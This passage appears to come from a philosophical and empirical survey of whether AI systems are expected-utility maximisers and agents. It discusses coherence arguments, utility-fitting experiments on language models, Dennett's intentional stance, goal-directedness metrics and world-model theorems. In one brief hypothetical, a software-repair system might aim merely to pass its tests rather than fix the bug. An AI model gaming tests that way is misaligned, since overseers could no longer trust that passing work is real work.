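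Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences which obey the axioms also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. A simple rescaling shows how. Let b(s) = 9·P(s) + 1, so that b is 1 for something impossible and 10 for something certain. This is not a probability function, and not only because of its range: if two events can't both happen, b for "one or the other" is 1 less than the sum of their separate values. Yet an agent with these degrees of belief could rank options by

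Σ (b(s) − 1)·u(s)

which is nine times the expected utility, and so puts the options in the same order. The engineer who had to choose between a rewrite and a patch would score them 5.40 and 5.67 instead of 0.60 and 0.63, and would still choose the patch.

A realist can reply that b is just P in other units. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* concerns how to tell different psychological models from different notations for the same model. The rescaling looks like a change of notation, since anyone who knows either b or P can work out the other.

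Other rival descriptions differ in substance. Suppose two diagnostic systems both recommend treating a patient. One puts the chance of disease at 60% and counts a missed case as bad as a needless treatment. The other puts the chance at 20% but counts a missed case as nine times as bad. A system should recommend treatment when the odds of disease, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a missed case to the harm from a needless treatment, exceed 1. The products are 1.5 and 2.25, so both systems recommend it. If a new test result halves the odds, the products fall to 0.75 and 1.125, and only the second system still recommends treatment. An observer who had seen only the original recommendations could not have predicted this difference.

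More choices would narrow the possibilities, but we would still need an argument that a function that fits the choices describes real beliefs. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) notes that the theorems don't show that a probability function constructed from preferences must match the agent's degrees of belief. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that the theorems fail at two purposes philosophers have given them, which are to say what utilities and degrees of belief are and to justify the rules of rationality.

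The "as if" reading is good enough for predicting more choices of the same kind. It's much less useful for predicting what a system will do in a new kind of situation, because that depends on what produces the choices.

### A utility function that fits any behaviour

Even the claim that a system acts as if it maximises expected utility is empty unless something limits what utility can depend on. Suppose h is the complete history of what a system did and what happened around it, and the utility function u assigns 1 to h and 0 to every other history. The system has then maximised u, since any other action would have produced a history worth 0. If chance affects events, u can instead assign 1 to every history in which the system acts as it is disposed to act, and 0 to the rest.

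Rohin Shah made this point about AI in *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018). One of his examples is a robot that only twitches, which maximises a utility function that assigns the highest utility to exactly those twitches. Similarly, the coffee drinker who paid three fees to get her own cup back has lost nothing by her own standards if she values paying those three fees in that order.

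The claim that a system maximises expected utility has content once utility can depend only on certain things, such as how much money the system ends up with or the state of the world when it finishes. Economists restrict utility in this way when they study consumers. Suppose a shopper buys basket X when basket Y would have cost less, and later buys Y when X would have cost less. If her utility depends only on what is in the basket, and more is always better, no utility function fits both purchases. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing language models this way. Andrews stresses that, by the theorems behind such tests, when a set of choices passes, some utility function fits all of them, so no further test of the same choices could show that the model is irrational. However, many utility functions may fit, and some of them may be terrible.

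A further safeguard is to fit a utility function to some of a system's choices and use it to predict the rest. The function that values one exact history fails this test, because no one can write it down until the system has made all its choices. A function fitted to the program that picks longer descriptions passes. Successful prediction therefore rules out the empty version of the claim that a system maximises expected utility, but it doesn't establish the realist version.

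### The argument that capable systems will become coherent

Some researchers expect competence to make a system's preferences consistent. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system able to improve itself would remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because these inconsistencies waste resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2017), with examples such as a hospital that puts no consistent price on saving a life. Suppose the hospital spends $2 million on a transplant that saves one patient, but refuses four safety measures that would each save a life for $500,000. It could have saved four people instead of one for the same money, so it has done worse by its own goal of saving lives.

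The argument has three steps. A system that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility will sometimes choose an option that is worse by its own standards than another available one. A highly capable system will avoid such choices, because its developers, its training or the system itself will correct them. Highly capable systems will therefore act as if they maximise expected utility.

Shah objects that maximising expected utility is compatible with any behaviour if utility can depend on whole histories. The hospital example avoids this by assuming that the system cares only about lives and money, but that assumption does not follow from consistency alone.

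Elliott Thornley disputes the first step in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). The theorems that people cite for it derive a utility function from the axioms, but they don't prove that anyone who breaks an axiom must lose something. Money pumps are supposed to show this, yet a system with gaps in its preferences can escape them by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), also concludes that the argument fails. One reason to doubt it is that a system only has to avoid the losses it actually meets, and removing a preference cycle that no one exploits may take effort better spent elsewhere.

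The best reply gives up the claim that inconsistency always leads to a loss and relies on what happens over many choices. Suppose a system cares about speed and memory but has no view on how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Each day it gets one of two offers, with equal probability: three units of speed for one of memory, or three units of memory for one of speed. It has no preference between either trade and staying as it is, so it always refuses. A money pump can't exploit it, since it never trades. But if it had accepted every offer for 100 days, it could expect to gain about 100 units of both speed and memory. Training that rewards both would therefore favour systems that trade one for the other at a steady rate. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, makes the related argument that an agent with incomplete preferences often has reason to fill in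 the gaps.

This argument gives good reason to expect a system to be consistent about the things that training rewards, in situations that come up often. It gives much less reason to expect consistent preferences about everything else, such as how a software system would rank political outcomes.

Research on forecasting offers some support for the narrower conclusion. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50% should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both guarantees a loss of 10 cents. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues found many inconsistencies of this general kind in language models' forecasts, and that the more consistent forecasts were also more accurate. He also reports that when Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on how its forecasts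 turned out, its forecasts became more consistent. However, accurate probabilities must be consistent because they all have to match the same world, and there is no similar reason for better task performance to make preferences consistent.

### Fitting utilities to language models

The best-known evidence that preferences also become more consistent comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked repeatedly, put the options in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers to the choices with the formula

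P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

They compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Models with higher scores had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% if choices were made by coin toss. Higher-scoring models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes, both when the question gave the probabilities and when the model had to infer them, such as for a future election. When the model had to infer the probabilities, the correlation between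 exam score and error was about −0.68, so differences in exam score account for a little under half of the variation in error.

Consistency did rise with competence in these models, but learning the training text well could explain both. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities were more alike, and they suspect this is because developers train the models on overlapping text. A model that had learned this text well could very consistently reproduce the way people usually rank outcomes, and it would also do better on exams.

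Some of their experiments bear on the realist reading. In one, they trained simple linear models, known as probes, to predict an outcome's utility from a language model's internal activity. The predictions were better for larger models, which suggests that large models encode something like the fitted utilities. But a probe can find information that a model never uses, so it can't establish that the encoded values cause the choices. In another experiment, they described situations that lead to better or worse results with certain probabilities. Larger models valued these situations more in line with their likely results, as someone choosing means to an end would. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, which suggests that it depended on what the models had learned about causes.

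They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is far better than chance with many paintings to choose from. But a model described as maximising its utility could still fail to do so in up to 40% of cases, even when it only had to name the option it most preferred.

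Extra reasoning may matter as much as size. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied them more often than models that answered at once. In choices between a sure sum and a gamble, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, nearly always took the option with the higher expected payoff. It would take a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5.

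Competence probably contributes to consistent choices, since a model that can work out expected payoffs can easily base its choices on them. But the ability to calculate did not give the model a stable attitude to risk. When Tak and colleagues prompted it to show fear, it almost stopped gambling, whatever the payoffs. In their tests, reasoning made models more consistent without such prompts, but also more responsive to them. If a line in a prompt can replace one set of consistent preferences with another, a good score on the axioms describes the model together with its prompt.

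*Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) also reported that larger models were more rational, using a benchmark that ranges from logic puzzles to economic games. Part of the score comes from psychological questionnaires, including one about how much the respondent enjoys thinking. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a model can describe itself as thoughtful without choosing consistently.

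### Changes that should make no difference

Mazeika and colleagues put the options in both orders and averaged the answers, which removes any general tendency to pick the first option. Buchanan and Foster measured such tendencies instead in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026). They asked 12 models to choose between investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

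When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk than another, all 12 models favoured it. The researchers also tested transitivity, using cases where a model ranked one investment above a second and the second above a third. Eleven models ranked the first above the third at least 95.7% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7% of the time. Random choices would score 50%, because the first two rankings are given and only the third is left to chance.

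The models did much worse when the options differed only in irrelevant ways. If options A and B are the same investment, a model should be equally likely to choose either letter. Nine of the 12 models put, on average, at least 95% of their probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the investor gets the same investment either way. But they removed the effect of position before testing transitivity and the preference for better investments, so the high scores on those tests are for corrected choices. In ordinary use nobody makes that correction, and when two options are almost equally good, their order could decide which one a model picks.

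Adding a third investment that was worse than the other two also changed the odds between those two. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smallest Llama model. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean the odds changed about fifteenfold. A model that had favoured A by 1,000 to 1 would still favour A by 65 to 1. But a model that had favoured A by only 3 to 1 could now favour B by 5 to 1.

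On this measure, consistency did not rise with competence. Buchanan and Foster tested a smaller and a larger model from each of five families, and in four families the smaller one scored higher. In the fifth, the two Claude models scored almost the same. But the measure penalises strong preferences, because the same slip in judgement changes a model's odds more when the model responds more strongly to differences in value. Buchanan and Foster also estimated the strength of this response, and in three of the four families where the smaller model did better, the larger one responded more strongly. Weaker preferences may therefore partly explain the smaller models' higher scores.

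The design of language models also guarantees some consistency. A model assigns a number to each possible answer, so its ranking of the options in any one question can't contain a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Cycles can appear only when answers to different questions are compared. Consistency also doesn't show that the preferences are the model's own in any deep sense. Buchanan and Foster retrained one Llama model to have whatever attitude to risk they chose, and its choices then closely matched their target.

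### Preferences offered as incentives

If fitted utilities represent what a model wants, it should try harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven language models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four domains: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving the lives of people from various countries, saving animals of various species, and adopting various policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and domain.

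They then asked the models for essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, one prompt promised an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other promised one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models, which was not shown the promises, judged which piece of writing was better.

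Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the writing done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), as would be expected if the promised outcome made no difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models could have done better work, and the judges could recognise it. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction stressing the importance of performing well, the resulting work won 76.8% of the time, with reliable improvements in 25 of the 28 combinations. Work from prompts that called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2% of the time. The models also responded to what the sponsor would fund. When the prize was something generally harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work from prompts that named no prize. The researchers had picked harmful causes that developers had probably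 trained the models to avoid.

Telling the models to try harder improved their work in most cases, which counts against one defence of the utility description. On that defence, even a low-ranked outcome may be worth having, since saving lives in any country is better than saving none, so a model that maximises expected utility should do its best for either prize if effort has no downside. But a model already doing its best should not have improved when told to try harder. Either effort had a downside for the models, in which case a better prize should have drawn more of it, or they did not treat the prizes as reasons to work. They may not have believed the prizes were real, which the experiment can't rule out.

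Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. Fitted preferences may still predict some other behaviour. They cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The fit between utilities and choices hardly varied between models. Average accuracy was 93.6% for Qwen3.5 9B and 95.6% for Qwen3.6 Plus, the highest of the seven. Because every model fits this well, a good fit does little to distinguish more capable models from less capable ones.

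### Choices that fit a model's own beliefs

Expected utility depends on probabilities as well as preferences over outcomes, and some researchers have asked models for their probabilities too. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models medical cases and asked each to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate session, they asked how likely the disease was. They used the answers to estimate how much weight each model's decisions gave to avoiding a missed case, a false alarm or a deferral. They needed the probabilities because, as with the two diagnostic systems, different combinations of probabilities and preferences can lead to the same decision.

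The estimated costs and stated probabilities accounted for 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. When the researchers put the model's own probability into the prompt, this rose to 85% to 100%. The models were poor at describing their own priorities, as the costs they gave when asked about the task in general matched only 24% to 58% of their decisions.

GPT-5 scored 75% for consistency with a high reasoning setting and 82% with a minimal one. When the prompt contained a probability, the scores were 100% and 87%. More reasoning seems to have helped the model apply a probability given in the prompt, but not act consistently on the one it would have given if asked. A model can also score highly by nearly always making the same choice. In some of the tasks, certain models nearly always deferred, which fits any set of costs in which deferring costs almost nothing. Yamin and colleagues also found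 that supplying a probability changed the estimated costs. If a model's beliefs and preferences were separate, new information should have changed only its beliefs.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) contains the clearest case of consistency without success. The researchers offered language models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, and asked the model to estimate its chance of success before it decided whether to accept.

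The models' decisions were approximately what expected utility theory would require, given their own estimates. But every model overestimated its chances. Suppose a model puts its chance of success at 80% on every task, when it is really 50%. If it cares only about average profit, it should accept every contract, and it will expect to earn 60 cents on each:

0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60

On average it will earn nothing. A model that could accurately predict which tasks it would solve would accept only those and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models differ only in how accurately they predict their own success, since both choose correctly given their own estimates.

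Barkan and colleagues found differences of this kind between real models. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract, even after seeing itself fail, and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. All the models were about equally consistent, but their profits varied a great deal. In a separate experiment on single programming tasks, newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could solve, although the Claude models did improve.

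Claude Sonnet 3.5's behaviour also shows how hard it is to infer beliefs from choices. It began to refuse many more contracts, but its stated chance of success fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong risk aversion. To refuse a contract it believed had a 70% chance of success, the model would have to count losing a dollar as more than 2.3 times as bad as gaining one is good. The model may also have acted on a lower probability of success than it reported. Expected utility theory is compatible with either explanation.

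## Does success show that the system is an agent?

The utilities that fit a system's choices may not correspond to anything inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system can still have beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it does. If he is right, success at reaching goals can be good evidence of agency even if no one has examined the system's internal workings.

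### Predicting a system by its goals

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. We expect an alarm clock to ring at the time shown on its dial, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act to further its goals based on its beliefs. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to leave her knight alone because it would lose a rook by taking it.

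In Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really is a believer. A user who expects the software-repair system to read an error message and change its edit is taking the intentional stance, and each time she is right, she has more reason to think the system is an agent in his sense. Correct predictions of failure count too. A chess player who has forgotten a rule will lose in predictable ways, because he acts sensibly on a false belief.

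The intentional stance also works, to some extent, for things few people would call agents. Dennett's examples include thermostats, clams, apple trees that are "cautious" about blossoming, and lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground. Dennett's requirement that the stance predict behavior "voluminously" helps distinguish these cases from stronger ones. Once we know that a thermostat turns the boiler off at 20 degrees, adding that it believes the room is warm enough gives us no new predictions. But assuming that a chess computer wants to win lets us predict what it will do in millions of positions.

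Dennett also denies that agency is only in the observer's mind. *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University course page, describes a Martian who predicts human affairs using only physics and finds an Earthling's successful predictions inexplicable. If a woman promises to be home by six, her neighbour can predict that she will arrive, whichever road she takes. The Martian could calculate every turn of the steering wheel and still miss what all the possible routes have in common. Dennett thinks this pattern is a fact about the woman, although we can see it only by treating her as someone with beliefs and goals.

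### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that no amount of good behaviour is enough to show intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason. His argument also applies to agency. He grants his opponents a definition of a "sensible" reply and considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say.

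He then imagines a machine that can hold a conversation of some fixed length, such as an hour. People can type only a finite number of things in an hour, so programmers could in principle write a table with a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the stored reply. It answers as well as a person, whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it has no intelligence because the programmers did the thinking when they wrote the replies.

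Block claims only that some ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up stored responses, don't count as thinking, so he doesn't require machines to think the way humans do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. For example, a person could carry on after the hour was up, while the machine would have nothing left to print. Programmers could build a larger table to last two hours, but that machine would also run out.

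If a judge makes 30 remarks, each chosen from only 1,000 possibilities, there are 10⁹⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build Block's table. This does not refute his argument, because he is asking whether sensible behaviour guarantees intelligence, and an imaginary exception is enough to show that it does not. Anyone studying a real system, however, can rule out a table of that size. A language model with a trillion stored numbers could hold only a minute fraction of the replies. If it answers sensibly across the whole range, it must be working most of them out by some shorter procedure.

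That procedure might still not involve goals. It could be a set of rules of thumb that each cover many cases. If a system fixes a bug that someone introduced yesterday in private code, it can't have stored that repair, but it may have stored a habit such as adding a check wherever a value might be missing. Success on novel tasks is therefore good evidence against memorised answers but weaker evidence against memorised methods. Such tasks are also useful only if nobody could have prepared the system for them. In Block's example, the machine has been prepared for every question, including those that seem original to the judge.

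### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, with a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, with a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. The calculation starts with equal odds on the two descriptions and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent divided by its probability if the system is a device. The first probability is an average over many possible goals, and the second is an average over many possible rules.

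They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The two hypotheses were that the triangle was an agent heading for one of the balloons, or a device that chose each move from its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 250 million to 1 that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent.

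Poor performance could be even stronger evidence of agency. In another run the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though the shortest route took 36. The odds that it was an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and the simple rules explained the long journey badly. So a system's efficiency is a poor guide to how strongly its behaviour supports describing it as an agent.

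The result also depends on which kinds of agent the researchers consider. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The odds overwhelmingly favoured an agent when the researchers allowed agents to change goals, but overwhelmingly favoured a device when they assumed a single fixed goal.

In the general version of the method, a device's starting weight is 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. A table with 10⁹⁰ entries would therefore have almost no weight, and anyone who applied the method to Block's machine would conclude that it was an agent. That conclusion would be reasonable given only the machine's behaviour, but on Block's view it would be wrong.

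This is because the method compares descriptions, not mechanisms. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be mostly a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short, so they think the network strongly invites the intentional stance.

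The general version also has a technical problem, because a device's rule could be "work out what an agent with this goal would do, and do that". Describing this device takes only a fixed amount more than describing the agent, so the odds in favour of an agent can never rise above a fixed limit, however long anyone watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. Since this can make everything look like an agent, they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals as well. Reasonable observers could set these penalties differently and reach different verdicts, which is why the paper's subtitle calls its definition of agency "relative".

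### Measuring how goal-directed a mouse is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), rather than a yes-or-no answer. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right. Cheese lies on one side, with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. To calculate the score for the goal of getting cheese:

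1. For each average level of success that a mouse could achieve, find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. These are the model mice. Here each one goes towards the cheese with some fixed probability q.
2. Choose the model mouse that best predicts the real one.
3. Measure how well it predicts, using the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to what the real mouse did, and subtract the same figure for random guessing.

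If the real mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p wherever the cheese is, the best model has q = p, and the score is

MEG = p·ln(p) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) + ln(2)

For a mouse that gets it right 75% of the time, the score is 0.75 × (−0.288) + 0.25 × (−1.386) + 0.693, or about 0.13. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the scores for 80% and 100%, and the others follow from their definition.

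| What the mouse does | How often it gets the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Usually goes towards it | 80% | 0.19 |
| Usually goes towards it | 75% | 0.13 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always goes right | 50% | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes right scores 0 because the position of the cheese makes no difference to it. But if the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score 0.69. An experimenter who never moved the cheese could not tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that only turns right. The mouse that avoids cheese gets the top score because its behaviour depends on the cheese as reliably as that of a mouse that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

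The score captures some of what a success rate alone would miss, but it still depends partly on ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might try hard to reach the cheese and still score 0.13. Everitt and colleagues have since proposed estimating a system's abilities first, so that researchers do not mistake low ability for a lack of goal-directedness.

Success at an easy goal also provides little evidence of agency, because many ways of behaving would achieve it. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a small grid with a cliff along one edge and enlarged the goal area from one square to four. They calculated the best possible behaviour for each size, and its score for aiming at the area fell as the area grew. The score stayed high when they instead looked for whichever goal best fitted the behaviour. The best route led to the nearest squares in the area, so the system appeared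 to be aiming only for those squares.

To measure how goal-directed a system is, researchers have to decide which features of the world a goal can refer to. If goals can refer to the system's own actions, every system that never acts randomly gets the maximum score for some goal, just as any behaviour fits some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. They also warn that a system may score low only because researchers didn't measure what it was aiming at.

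A high score doesn't make something an agent either. A thermostat that always switches its boiler correctly gets the maximum score for keeping the room warm. MacDermott and colleagues present goal-directedness as one key aspect of agency, and accounts that require more would need other evidence.

### Whether goal-directedness is objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its counterexamples concern goals that the system can't affect. If a mouse is looking for cheese in a grid that contains none, every strategy is equally good, so wandering at random is also the best way to pursue cheese. A stone that "craves" cheese can't move, so staying still is the best it can do. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random behaviour is again as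 good as any other.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system never scores above 0 for a goal it can't influence, so MEG is 0 in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This reply is weak, because a score of 0 means that assuming the goal does not help us predict the system, and we should expect equal scores of 0 when no behaviour could provide evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard also say that problems of this type could easily be fixed.

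Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is better. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or relief from hunger, and it would make the same run in each case. An experimenter could test one alternative by replacing the cheese with yellow wax, but there would always be others. Stated goals raise the same difficulty, since a system that repairs software might be aiming to fix the bug, to pass these tests, or to pass them before its time runs out.

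They also imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one mouse walks away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What each should do depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG is easiest to calculate when a single system acts in a world that does not reason about it. AI agents that work with people and with each other are rarely in that situation.

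Researchers might avoid these problems by looking for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since very different settings can achieve the same thing. But the networks only sorted points into groups, and the program was given their settings, not their activity while they worked, so the experiment is poor evidence about whether researchers could find goals in a system that plans and acts.

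Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness reveals a relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. They accept that such measures can still be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. This is a significant concession, because people can be right or wrong about a relative measurement once they agree on what to measure against. For example, a passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, but people who agree on which to use can still get the speed right or wrong. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the mouse's options and on the goal will calculate the same score from the same behaviour.

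They may still disagree about which goal the mouse really has. Rajcic and Søgaard say that anyone who follows Dennett has to give up objective measurement, because several interpretations can predict equally well. Dennett would reject that conclusion, since he calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon. For AI, it is often enough to rule out particular alternatives. If moving the tests to a different folder makes the repair system stop working on the bug, we have reason to doubt that fixing the bug was its goal, even if nobody can list every goal it might have had.

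### From behaviour to structure

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He admitted that neither term had a clear meaning and that part of the task was to find definitions that made the answer interesting. He did not think a giant lookup table was a straightforward counterexample, because it might take an agent to fill one in. He conjectured that wherever we find agent-like behaviour, there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention.

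The conjecture could be true without helping someone who wants to know whether a particular system is an agent. The agents behind Block's machine are its programmers. A language model learned from text that people wrote while pursuing their own goals, so its history is certain to include agency, but that doesn't show whether the model itself has any. Alex Altair's *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem* (2024) looks for a more helpful version. He proposes limiting the length of the program, so that a huge lookup table won't fit, and asks whether a short program that does well in many environments must be built like an agent. He presents this as an open problem.

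The strongest proven result concerns only an agent's information about the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. In the theorem, a "world model" is an estimate of the probability that an action taken in one state will lead to another state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators.

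The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and always responds in the same way to the same goal and history.
- It can attempt goals that consist of up to *n* steps in order, or of a choice between several such sequences. For every one of these goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

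The assumption about success replaces the axioms of decision theory. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent is rational, only that it is competent at the goals it receives. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate 70% of the time, and that the observer doesn't know this. She gives the agent the goal of pressing one of two buttons and then pulling the lever ten times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the gate opens at most *r* times. If it presses the right button, it succeeds if the gate opens more than *r* times.

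If *r* is 6, the left button gives a 35% chance of success and the right button 65%, so a competent agent presses right. If *r* is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it presses left. The observer sees the agent switch at 7 out of 10 and infers that the gate opens about 70% of the time. She can repeat this for every action and every pair of states until she has a complete model of the environment. She learned all of it from the agent's choices, so the information must have been in whatever produced those choices.

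Longer goals give better estimates. With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. The same bound holds for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate if its goals are about nine times as long. Rare events are an exception, because an agent can do well without distinguishing an event that happens once in a thousand times from one that happens once in ten thousand.

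An agent that cares only about the next step does not need such a model. To open the gate on the next pull, it has to know which lever is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from an agent that is perfect at such goals.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumption about success. The method still recovered accurate models on average, and the accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

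Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the other assumptions, so that the result also covers agents that choose partly at random and agents that can't see everything about their environment. He also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough. For agents that randomise, he requires δ to be below one half. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising, although an observer can extract only a less accurate model from it.

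This result goes further than earlier ones. The "good regulator" theorem of 1970 is supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it proves only that such a controller does not act randomly, which would be true even of a controller that did the same thing in every state. Savage's theorem lets an observer assign beliefs to an agent, but those beliefs need not be true, whereas the model in the new result has to be close to the real environment.

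The theorem is harder to apply to AI systems in use. A benchmark tests goals of various lengths, but not all the goals the proof requires, and scores are rarely compared with the best possible performance. Workplaces also change. Given the theorem, success at many long and varied tasks makes it more plausible that an AI system has learned how its surroundings work, but does not prove it.

### Why a world model is not a goal or a reason

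Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem leaves most of the question about agency open. In the proof, the observer supplies every goal, and the agent is a rule that takes a goal and a history and returns an action. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the system has goals of its own. A system can also contain a detailed model of the world without having goals, as a weather simulation does.

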